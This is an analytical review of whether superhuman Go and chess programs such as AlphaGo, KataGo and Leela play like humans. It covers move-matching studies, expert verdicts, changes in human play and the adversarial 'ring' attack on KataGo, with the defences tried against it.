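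Ruoss and colleagues didn't report how often their network chose human moves, but they did ask chess masters to look at its games. The masters thought its style was distinct from Stockfish's, and one found it "more enjoyable than playing a normal engine". It tended to sacrifice pieces for an attack, sometimes unsoundly, and most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder, much as human attackers lose. Since the network learned only from Stockfish, the difference in style hints that some of what people dislike about engine play comes from the search, but a few comments on selected games can't establish this.

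Later networks are stronger. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break, and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeated the approach of learning from Stockfish, using the newer Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 network plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The network won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100. Search still adds a lot of strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the April 2026 ratings of the full programs, with search, as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a computer scale that isn't comparable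 with Lichess ratings.

Now that raw networks are this strong, claim B is easier to test than it was with AlphaGo Zero's raw network. A raw network needs only one evaluation per position, so running BT4 and its successors on Maia's test games would take little compute.

An appendix by Jacob and colleagues already contains a partial test of this kind for Go. They measured how often three self-taught KataGo networks, with 6, 10 and 15 blocks of layers, chose the same moves as professionals. The results were about 35%, 43% and 43%. The networks ranged in strength from upper amateur to superhuman, so agreement seems to have risen with strength at first and then levelled off. That fits claim A and counts slightly against claim B. But rounding could have hidden a rise of a point or less between the last two networks, and the appendix doesn't say how much the networks searched.

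### Slack moves

Some inhuman play comes from the goal a program is trained to pursue. AlphaGo and AlphaZero get no extra reward for winning a Go game by more points, so when they are comfortably ahead they often make "slack" moves, which give away points for no reason a human can see.

Suppose Black leads by 10 points near the end of a game. One move defends a corner, keeps the whole lead and wins 99.0% of the time. Another gives up three points in the corner but removes White's last chance to start a complicated fight, and wins 99.4% of the time. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second move, while a human player would keep the three points. In many positions the two moves are almost equally likely to win, say 99.9% each, and tiny errors in the estimates decide the program's choice.

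Human players share part of this behaviour. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games prefer simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. People also give up a few points for safety, but they don't give up points when safety isn't at stake.

KataGo changed this by adding a small reward for points to the search's main reward for winning. In a simplified version, a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and each point of the lead adds 0.01. The move that keeps the corner is then worth 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08, and the slack move 0.988 + 0.07 = 1.058. The program therefore keeps the corner, which leaves it three points further ahead but slightly less likely to win. KataGo's actual bonus flattens out for large leads, so the program doesn't take serious risks to win by more.

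KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, a change separate from the reward. In a two-day experiment, Wu found that a version without these predictions was 190 Elo weaker after the same amount of computation. He suggests that when a program loses because it misjudged one part of the board, the ownership of each point shows which part, unlike the result alone. Human players also count territory area by area, so here a more human way of reading the board coincided with faster learning.

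Slack moves are a clear counterexample to claim C. Superhuman programs regularly made these inhuman moves, and removing them required changing the programs' goal rather than making them stronger. Under the rules of Go, a move that keeps a certain win is perfect regardless of the margin. Slack moves didn't visibly lead to losses either. AlphaGo Master, which had no reward for points, won all 60 of its online games against professionals. Slack moves could still be dangerous if the program has misjudged the position, because the points it gave away might have made up for the error.

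The same indifference did cause trouble in chess. Stockfish's evaluations in Ruoss and colleagues' training data counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so their network was not trained to prefer mate in three moves to mate in five. It can start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. They fixed this by playing Stockfish's move whenever the network's five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%. The indifference matters less in Go because the board fills up and the game ends by itself, while a winning chess player still has to deliver checkmate.

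It isn't clear that the reward for points made KataGo's moves more human on average. Its networks matched about 43% of professional moves, while AlphaGo Zero, which had no such reward, matched 51.3%. The two tests used different collections of games, so the gap may be unrelated to the reward. Training two networks that differ only in this reward would settle the question. Slack moves may also be too rare to affect the match rate much, since they arise only when one side is well ahead.

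### What human games add

If strength explained all of human play, a strong self-taught network would predict human moves as well as a network trained on human games. Three tests each compared the two kinds of network on the same positions.

| Test | Self-taught network | Human-trained network | Self-taught as a share of human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals, AlphaGo Zero | 51.3% | 54.3% | 94% |
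| Chess players rated 1900, Leela | 46.0% | 52.9% | 87% |
| Go professionals, KataGo | about 43% | 57.8% | about 74% |

A network that has never seen a human game can therefore reach at least three-quarters of the accuracy of one trained to imitate people. The human-trained network in the first row learned from amateurs, which makes AlphaGo Zero look better, while the one in the last row learned from professionals. The chess figure also makes the self-taught network look better, because newer networks imitate people more accurately. On a test where Maia matched 51.6% of human moves, Allie matched 55.7% and Maia-3 matched 57.1%.

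Some of the remaining difference can't be a matter of skill. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Maia predicted human moves about 3 percentage points better when it could see the previous 12 half-moves. Perfect play depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as the one on repeated positions. The earlier moves help because people carry on with plans and keep their attention on one part of the board, even when another move would be better. Fashion probably also contributes to the difference, which is presumably why KataGo's human-imitation network can take a game's year into account.

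The rating of the players a network learns from affects its moves about as much as whether it learns from human games or self-play. Maia 1900, a network trained on games by 1900-rated players, matched 52.9% of their moves but only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. That 46% is no better than the best match Leela, which learned from self-play, achieved with players of any rating. Maia 1900 chose the same move as Maia 1100 in 65% of positions and the same move as Leela's strongest version in 63%.

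Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size had only a small effect on how well it predicted human moves, because the supply of human games was the main limit. This doesn't fit well with the idea that larger networks play more like humans, at least when the training data stay the same.

Networks trained to imitate human moves also don't necessarily play at the strength of the people they imitate. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia 1900 without search plays hundreds of Elo below the people it learned from, except in very fast games. The weakest Maia networks outplay the people they learned from when they always choose the likeliest move, because this leaves out individual players' mistakes. In Go, networks trained on masters' games have reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers. They have learned which moves strong players make, but without search they can't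 calculate when the usual move fails, as a strong player can.

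## What expert players see, and how their own play has changed

Expert players have disagreed sharply about how human these programs look, partly because they were judging different programs and games. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* quotes Lee Sedol's reaction to AlphaGo, and Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* collected other reactions a year later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quoted several champions on AlphaGo's successor. Most recently, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, gave his verdict in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

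| Date | Expert | Program and game | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo, Go | "Its style was different" |
| October 2017 | Michael Redmond, Go professional | A later AlphaGo playing itself, Go | "some inhuman element" |
| December 2018 | Garry Kasparov | AlphaZero, chess | "much like my own" |
| December 2018 | Matthew Sadler, chess grandmaster | AlphaZero, chess | "very human sense of consistent purpose" |
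| December 2018 | Yoshiharu Habu, shogi champion | AlphaZero, shogi | Some moves go against shogi theory |
| July 2026 | Shin Jin-seo | KataGo, Go | "too perfect" |

Redmond was studying 55 games that DeepMind had released in May 2017. They were played by a version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero's games weren't public yet. But Kasparov and Sadler found human qualities in a program that had learned without human games. So whether a program learned from human games doesn't determine whether experts will find it human.

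Hassabis called AlphaZero's play "almost alien" in 2017. In an article for Google DeepMind (2026), he wrote more mildly that AlphaZero came up with "interesting new strategies", even though people had already analysed chess heavily with computers.

### Compared with whom?

In Science, Kasparov compared AlphaZero with other programs. He recalled the common belief that machines would approach perfect chess through endless dry manoeuvring and mostly draw. AlphaZero instead put piece activity ahead of extra material, in positions that looked risky to him. He also wrote that machines don't generate chess moves the way humans do. The two remarks are compatible because the first is about the style of the games and the second is about how the program finds its moves.

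Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, both said its style was unlike that of any traditional chess engine. Sadler said that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift when they can't calculate a solution, whereas AlphaZero seemed to follow a plan. Regan said its analysis also differed from top grandmaster play, so the human sense of purpose that Sadler noticed didn't mean it chose the moves a grandmaster would.

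Redmond thought that humans had built up knowledge that was most useful on the sides and corners, and that AlphaGo was less biased towards those areas, so its moves in the centre were harder to understand. Will Lockhart, who co-directed a documentary about Go, noticed that AlphaGo seemed to fight several battles at once, where a person would concentrate on a smaller area. Redmond also said that people learn Go through stories about what each side is trying to do. He struggled to attach stories to AlphaGo's moves, especially in the opening, when the result is furthest away.

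How strange a program looks also depends on its opponent. Lockhart thought AlphaGo's play looked simple against Ke Jie, then the world's top player, because it calmly defused every threat. Its games against itself reminded him of "people sword-fighting on a tightrope". A weaker opponent probably lets a program win with simple moves, so experts who watch it play humans may find it less strange than those who watch it play itself.

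Redmond suspected that AlphaGo still made mistakes. He thought people might respond better than it did in a few joseki that they had analysed for generations, and he didn't look for mistakes among its strangest moves. This was hard to check because both copies of the program seemed to avoid those joseki. It is only one expert's impression, but it goes against claim C, under which the mistakes would be among the moves that look least human.

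After beating KataGo two games to one in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points, Shin Jin-seo said its weakness was that it didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. This is almost the opposite of Kasparov's praise. A human who is 18 points behind sets traps and hopes for a mistake, but a program trained against copies of itself chooses moves as if its opponent will see through such traps.

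This trait also depends more on training than on strength. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, explained that KataGo has an optional handicap mode. Its developers trained this mode by matching a KataGo that searches more against one that searches less, so the stronger side learned to try aggressive moves that its opponent couldn't work out. Morse said that some of these features were reduced for the match against Shin Jin-seo, though they may not have been off altogether. KataGo's second move of the first game approached a black stone from an unusual distance. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point. The move also made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost the game.

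Morse thought that Shin Jin-seo was the better calculator in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several possible positions was better. Sadler had said something similar about chess in 2018, when he wrote that AlphaZero excelled in positions that call for "feeling" or "intuition". Both were describing an ability that people usually think of as human, but a program that has more of it than any person will still choose moves that people can't explain. Kim, a leading professional, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that AI seems to be thinking "in a higher dimension" (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, 2026, in *Article*).

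### A blind test

All these experts knew who was playing. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 chess players, with an average Lichess rating of 1564, to say whether unidentified opponents were humans or engines. Each player played eight games with five minutes on the clock, starting from a roughly equal position at move 10. Every opponent took about ten seconds per move, because instant replies can reveal that an opponent is an engine.

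There were four kinds of opponent, and each played 48 games.

| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine |
|---|---|---|
| A person rated 1136 | 34 | 14 |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 33 | 15 |
| Stockfish, weakened | 18 | 30 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 36 |

The players couldn't tell Maia from a person. They recognised full-strength Stockfish in 75% of its games, but they also took the human opponent for an engine in 29% of his. Weakening Stockfish brought it closer to human strength without making its play much more human. The weakened version is designed to play a lower-ranked move occasionally, and players thinking aloud used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against it than against any other opponent.

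Strength probably explains much of the result. The players mostly beat Maia and the human opponent, and almost always lost to full-strength Stockfish. They often cited blunders as their reason for thinking an opponent was human. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that players may have labelled strong opponents as machines, and a hidden grandmaster might have been taken for a machine almost as often as Stockfish was. Higher-rated players were more often right about full-strength Stockfish and more often wrong about Maia, but with only 24 players neither trend was statistically significant.

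None of the opponents had learned by self-play, so the experiment can't show whether Kasparov was right about AlphaZero. A fair test of his view would be to give experts unlabelled games by grandmasters, Stockfish and Leela, with both programs limited to grandmaster strength.

### Human players have changed too

A program can start to look more or less human because people's play has changed. Human play in Go was changing long before programs were any good at the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening whose eighth move became popular with professionals in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called the move poor, and it soon vanished from professional games. A program that chose that move would have matched professional play in 1995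 but not a few years later.

Programs now have far more influence than Go Seigen did. According to Nextgov, professionals were trying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments by October 2017, although nobody fully understood why they worked.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured what happened to professional play. They took 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games between 1950 and 2021, and had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each. They scored every human move like this:

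quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the human's move 52%, the human's move scores 97%, which is 100% minus the 3-point difference. By this measure, the average quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

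New moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, the move that first took a game out of known sequences was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

Memorising KataGo's moves can't explain all the improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues left those out, the remaining moves still improved after AlphaGo. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move, which would have ended any sequence they had memorised.

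One weakness of the study is that it uses KataGo to score the moves of players who may have learned from KataGo or similar programs. If KataGo overrates some kind of position and professionals pick up the same preference, their scores rise whether or not they are playing better. Still, Shin Jin-seo's match suggests the improvement is real. He said that at first he couldn't win a single practice game with two stones against a similar program, but he won more as he prepared. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI.

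A natural experiment also provides evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to a strong program did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program of this type, released in early 2017. Move quality levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, and younger players gained the most.

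### How closely people follow the programs

Professionals now study with KataGo every day. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, gives a rough average of 28.5% for professionals in the Korean league. Neither number can be compared with the 40% in the study by Shin and colleagues, which covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

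In some positions, players can copy programs for many moves. In the second game of the 2026 match, KataGo began one of the longest and most complicated joseki that players have learned from programs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. A move-matching test would count most of these moves as agreement between a human and a program, but they matched because Shin had memorised the sequence.

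Morse thinks players also learned something more general. They expected to copy the programs' new patterns, but found that a program will abandon any pattern halfway if another part of the board is more urgent. Professionals who adopt this habit will play more like KataGo even in positions they have never studied with it.

Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 Go games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace had returned to its level before AlphaGo. The main families of openings are still those that people developed in the twentieth century. These findings suggest that Ke Jie was too harsh, at least about the opening, when he declared after losing to AlphaGo in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human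 Creativity*).

Beheim's measure compares each year with the one before, so a single permanent change would also appear as a brief spike, and the slower pace doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings. The survival of the old families is better evidence of continuity, because professionals who train with self-taught programs every day would presumably have dropped them by now if the programs had rejected them. But the first two moves usually place a stone in each of two corners, which leaves plenty of room to differ later. Together with the study by Shin and colleagues, the results suggest that the broad layout of human openings survived while many details changed.

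Beheim also points out that the answer depends on which humans we mean. He writes that AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016, but would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and "totally alien" to players of the feudal era.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar drift over 300 years of recorded games. A program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the human's move more often in later games, and the rise became much steeper after 2017. People could have copied the program only in those last few years, so the earlier rise is evidence that human play really did move toward the program's. It is unclear how much of that earlier rise reflects greater skill. Shin and colleagues found little improvement between 1950 and 2016, so most of the gain in skill may have come before 1950, or part of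 the rise may come from changes of fashion between equally good openings.

### Chess players had engines earlier

In chess, the new programs made a less visible difference. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of the 20 best players, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best players over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. They compared every move with Stockfish 16's choice. The top players' agreement with Stockfish began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s and dipped slightly at the end of that decade. There was no jump after AlphaZero. The clearest sudden improvement was among juniors in the late 1990s, when home computers, strong chess software and the internet arrived.

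Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". His account and the study's result can both be true, because a change of style may replace one good move with another without bringing a player closer to Stockfish. The study also left out the first ten moves of each game, where borrowed ideas would be easiest to find. The best chess players had been studying with engines stronger than themselves since the mid-2000s, so they had less to learn from AlphaZero than Go players did from AlphaGo.

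### Using older games

Human improvement alone can raise move-matching accuracy. In the simple agreement model, if a program is right 90% of the time and a human is right 50% of the time, they agree in 46% of positions. If only the human improves, to 55%, agreement rises to 51%. Carlson's figures for professional Go show a similar shift of about three points in ten years, which is more than the gap between AlphaGo Zero's two training runs.

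Testing every version of a program on the same games removes only part of the problem if the games are recent. Professionals in 2025 had trained with strong versions of KataGo, so a strong version would score well on their games partly because the players had learned from it. A weak version that nobody studied would not have this advantage. The strong version could then look more human even if self-play had not made its play more human.

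A fixed set of games from before the programs avoids this problem, because the players can't have copied the programs' moves. For Go, that means games played before March 2016. AlphaGo Zero's test is fairly safe from copying because its games weren't public when Silver and colleagues reported the result, though some professionals could have borrowed ideas from earlier versions. Very old games are less suitable because the compensation points White receives for moving second were once smaller or absent, and Beheim notes that this changed how boldly each side needed to play. A program trained under modern rules might disagree with a nineteenth-century master only because they were playing for different scores. Games from the last years before AlphaGo are therefore the best choice.

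In chess the cut-off has to come much earlier, probably in the mid-1990s. The Lichess games that McIlroy-Young and colleagues used are far more recent, so some of those players may have learned their moves from engines. But for decades people had mostly studied engines of Stockfish's type, so copying should have favoured Stockfish. Leela matched the players' moves more often, so copying is unlikely to be the main reason for its higher match rate.

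## Whether inhuman moves turned out to be mistakes

According to Claim C, a superhuman program's inhuman moves are probably faults that more training would remove. The strength of this inference depends on how often experts reject the program's mistakes and how often they reject its sound moves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a program's moves are mistakes, and that experts reject 60% of the mistakes and 10% of the sound moves. Out of 1,000 moves, 50 are mistakes, and the experts reject 30 of them. They also reject 95 of the 950 sound moves. A rejected move is then a mistake with probability 30/125, or 24%. Of the 875 moves the experts accept, only 20 are mistakes, or about 2%. So a move that looks odd to experts is more likely to be a mistake, but in this example about three out of four odd moves are still sound.

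If the program improves until only 1% of its moves are mistakes, and experts still reject mistakes and sound moves at the same rates, the probability that a rejected move is a mistake drops to about 6%. The kind of position also matters, because experts judge simple captures far more reliably than openings. If they rejected 95% of mistakes and only 2% of sound moves, a rejected move would be a mistake 71% of the time, even at the original error rate of 5%.

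Claim C could also mean only that a program with inhuman habits is still imperfect. Every program that plays full-size Go or chess is surely imperfect, but its inhuman moves are little evidence of that. The experts in the example would also reject 10% of a perfect program's moves, and a perfect chess player would have to make some of the incomprehensible endgame moves recorded in tablebases.

Nobody has measured these rates for a real program. The evidence is mostly a handful of famous cases, which people remember because they turned out brilliantly or disastrously. These cases can show what kinds of odd move exist, but not how common each kind is.

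### Odd moves that held up

AlphaGo made the best-known inhuman move in Go in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Most professionals would not have considered it, and Redmond, who was commentating, called it creative and unique. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems that learn from rewards, says the move defied centuries of conventional wisdom.

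AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. Analysis by a later, stronger program is more useful. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would first have made another exchange of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. By some accounts of later engine analysis, move 37 was very good but not quite the best move, and Lee's reply was the right one, so the chances of winning barely changed. The move was probably less important than its fame suggests, but it wasn't a mistake in any ordinary sense.

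This version of AlphaGo first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server, then improved by playing against itself. The reasoning behind claim C treats an inhuman move as a flaw that training hasn't corrected yet. But this program started with humanlike play, and further training and search made it less human.

The early 3-3 invasion had a larger effect on human play. The invader usually secures the territory in the corner, while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Professionals often invaded later in the game. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players had long disparaged the textbook sequence as unsuitable for the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo invaded early anyway, but it left out the last few exchanges of the sequence, which kept the corner slightly unsettled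 and gave the opponent less influence.

By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game, and it has since become a normal part of professional openings. The stronger AlphaGo Zero also favoured the invasion, whereas claim C predicts that stronger programs would drop it. Later programs don't rate it as a great improvement, though. In one early position, DeepMind's AlphaGo teaching tool rated a 3-3 invasion only 0.1 percentage points above a player's corner enclosure. The experts' old judgement was also partly right, because they had rejected the full textbook sequence, which AlphaGo didn't play.

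Other examples are harder to judge. In one game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that this brings "only defeat". The stones made only four points of territory but kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo later built a winning advantage. Baker and Fan were presenting DeepMind's own program, so they had a reason to pick games in which a strange idea worked. AlphaGo also won nearly all its games, so it could have won even after playing poor moves. Adoption by people who want to win is better evidence. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, used AlphaGo's new variation of the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated joseki, in a tournament game and won.

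### A draw that a human would decline

Some inhuman moves are neither better nor worse than the human choice against perfect play. AlphaGo's slack moves, for example, give away points but not the win. Schut and colleagues describe a chess example in which AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4 and forces a draw. A human would rather play on, because the opponent might still make a mistake.

If the position is a draw with best play, g4 doesn't change the theoretical result. Against a person who would have made a mistake later, though, it could turn a win into a draw. AlphaZero trained against equally strong copies of itself, which gave it little basis for predicting that mistake, and more self-play wouldn't necessarily stop it from playing g4. Developers who wanted a program to keep playing for a win would probably have to train it against weaker opponents, as KataGo's developers did for its handicap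 mode.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo also played some inhuman moves that were mistakes. A famous example comes from its fourth game against Lee Sedol, after it had won the first three. Commentators thought Lee was losing again when, at move 78, he wedged a stone into AlphaGo's position in the centre. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he hadn't seen it coming.

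AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and the estimate didn't collapse until move 87. From then until move 101 it made a series of very bad moves, which David Ormerod, who analysed the game for a Go website, considered typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. Commentators thought Lee had taken the lead by move 92, so these strange moves probably did real damage. But the earlier misjudgement that set off the collapse produced less conspicuous moves, so someone looking only for bizarre ones would have noticed the problem several moves too late.

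A Go player later tested the position with Leela Zero, which never considered Lee's move, even after millions of simulations. Either the move was bad or Leela Zero had the same blind spot as AlphaGo. So a program's rejection of a human move is also imperfect evidence that the move is wrong.

AlphaGo's developers suggested that the problem may have arisen because the right answer was too deep in the search tree or because the training set contained too few similar positions. They reported that they had fixed it in the latest version. David Silver, who led the project, later called such misjudgements "delusions" and mentioned them when explaining why learning by self-play alone had produced a stronger program.

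This gives claim C some support, since the strange moves were mistakes and a later version apparently no longer had the problem. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that played Lee shows that it was much stronger, but it could still have had delusions that an opponent not designed to find them didn't expose.

In 2017 there was a plausible reason to think that AlphaZero-style systems had few weaknesses left and would be very hard to trick. In a Reddit Q&A, Silver credited tree search with making AlphaGo Zero's training stable. In the same discussion, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar training method, argued that an opponent who tries to lead the program into unfamiliar positions will usually have to play moves that the search has already found strong replies to. He added that the search should discover and correct a weakness before the network learns to aim for positions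 that exploit it.

### The attack on KataGo

In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that a Go program trained to beat KataGo could trick it almost every time. This attacker learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to the parameters. It trained against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it won.

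The first attacker exploited a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained another attacker.

The new attacker beat KataGo on the board. It builds a small, safe group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones now form a large ring, which the attacker surrounds in turn from the outside and eventually captures. For most of the game KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99%, and often it recognises the danger only one move before it loses the ring, when it is too late. These are the attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

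| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations per move. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour to choose each move on high-end home hardware. More search clearly helps, but not nearly enough to be a practical defence. The attacker used only 600 simulations per move, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

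The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. Under the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, such cycles should be less common at the highest levels of skill. Their experiments used programs built to play well or to lose, none of which had trained to exploit one particular champion.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against the strong Go programs ELF OpenGo,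 FineArt and Sai.

This case is the strongest support for claim C. KataGo lost the game because it failed to protect a huge group that an amateur would have seen was in danger. Human judgement is very reliable in such positions, as in the example where 71% of rejected moves are mistakes.

Even so, the weakness was revealed by an opponent trained specifically to find weaknesses, not by KataGo's inhuman moves. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the problem before. Rings of this kind hardly ever occur in normal games, so KataGo had few chances to misplay one in public.

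### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the leading explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the attack. The explanation concerns liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, so counting them correctly is basic to the game.

KataGo's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suspects that it learned to count liberties by passing a running total along the stones. Each stone would receive the number of liberties to its east, add any of its own and send the sum west, with similar counts travelling in the other directions.

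This method works if the group is shaped like a branching tree, because no total can return to the stone where it began. On a ring, a total can come back around and include the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties might then appear to have six or nine, and so seem safe. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple method almost always gives the right answer.

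The post's author doubted that this fully explained the error, since KataGo could solve other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his explanation. When he edited a position to break the ring but left everything else important in place, KataGo no longer misjudged it. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* offers some evidence from the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. A later version of KataGo trained on ring positions showed changes in the same places.

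If Wu is right, KataGo learned something very close to the human concept of a liberty, but not the concept itself. A probe like the one McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero would probably have found the human concept anyway, because its test positions came from ordinary human games, where large rings are rare and the two concepts nearly always lead to the same answer.

### Attempts to repair it

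KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as players found more kinds of ring. Within two months the network's evaluations of many ring positions had changed greatly. In May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move.

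The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing a ring but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. The table shows results from both studies.

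| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions added | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
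| KataGo, May 2024, new attacks added | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The results show that every defended program still had a weakness that an attacker could find, usually with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender. The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. For example, KataGo's loss rate rose from 47% to 65% during 2023, but that doesn't mean further training on rings made it worse.

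The arms race helped most. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker in the series except the last. The new attacker, which trained separately, won 4% of its games once KataGo searched 4,096 simulations, compared with 97% for the original attacker at that level before any defence. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

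Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo kept beating the old attackers in later rounds of this race, so it wasn't forgetting its defences. But it failed to generalise from one kind of ring to the next. The rings differed in size and in what lay inside them, though to a human these differences were subtle and made the defence no harder. A commenter under *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that KataGo might instead keep forgetting how to defend against rings in one corner as it learned to defend against them in another.

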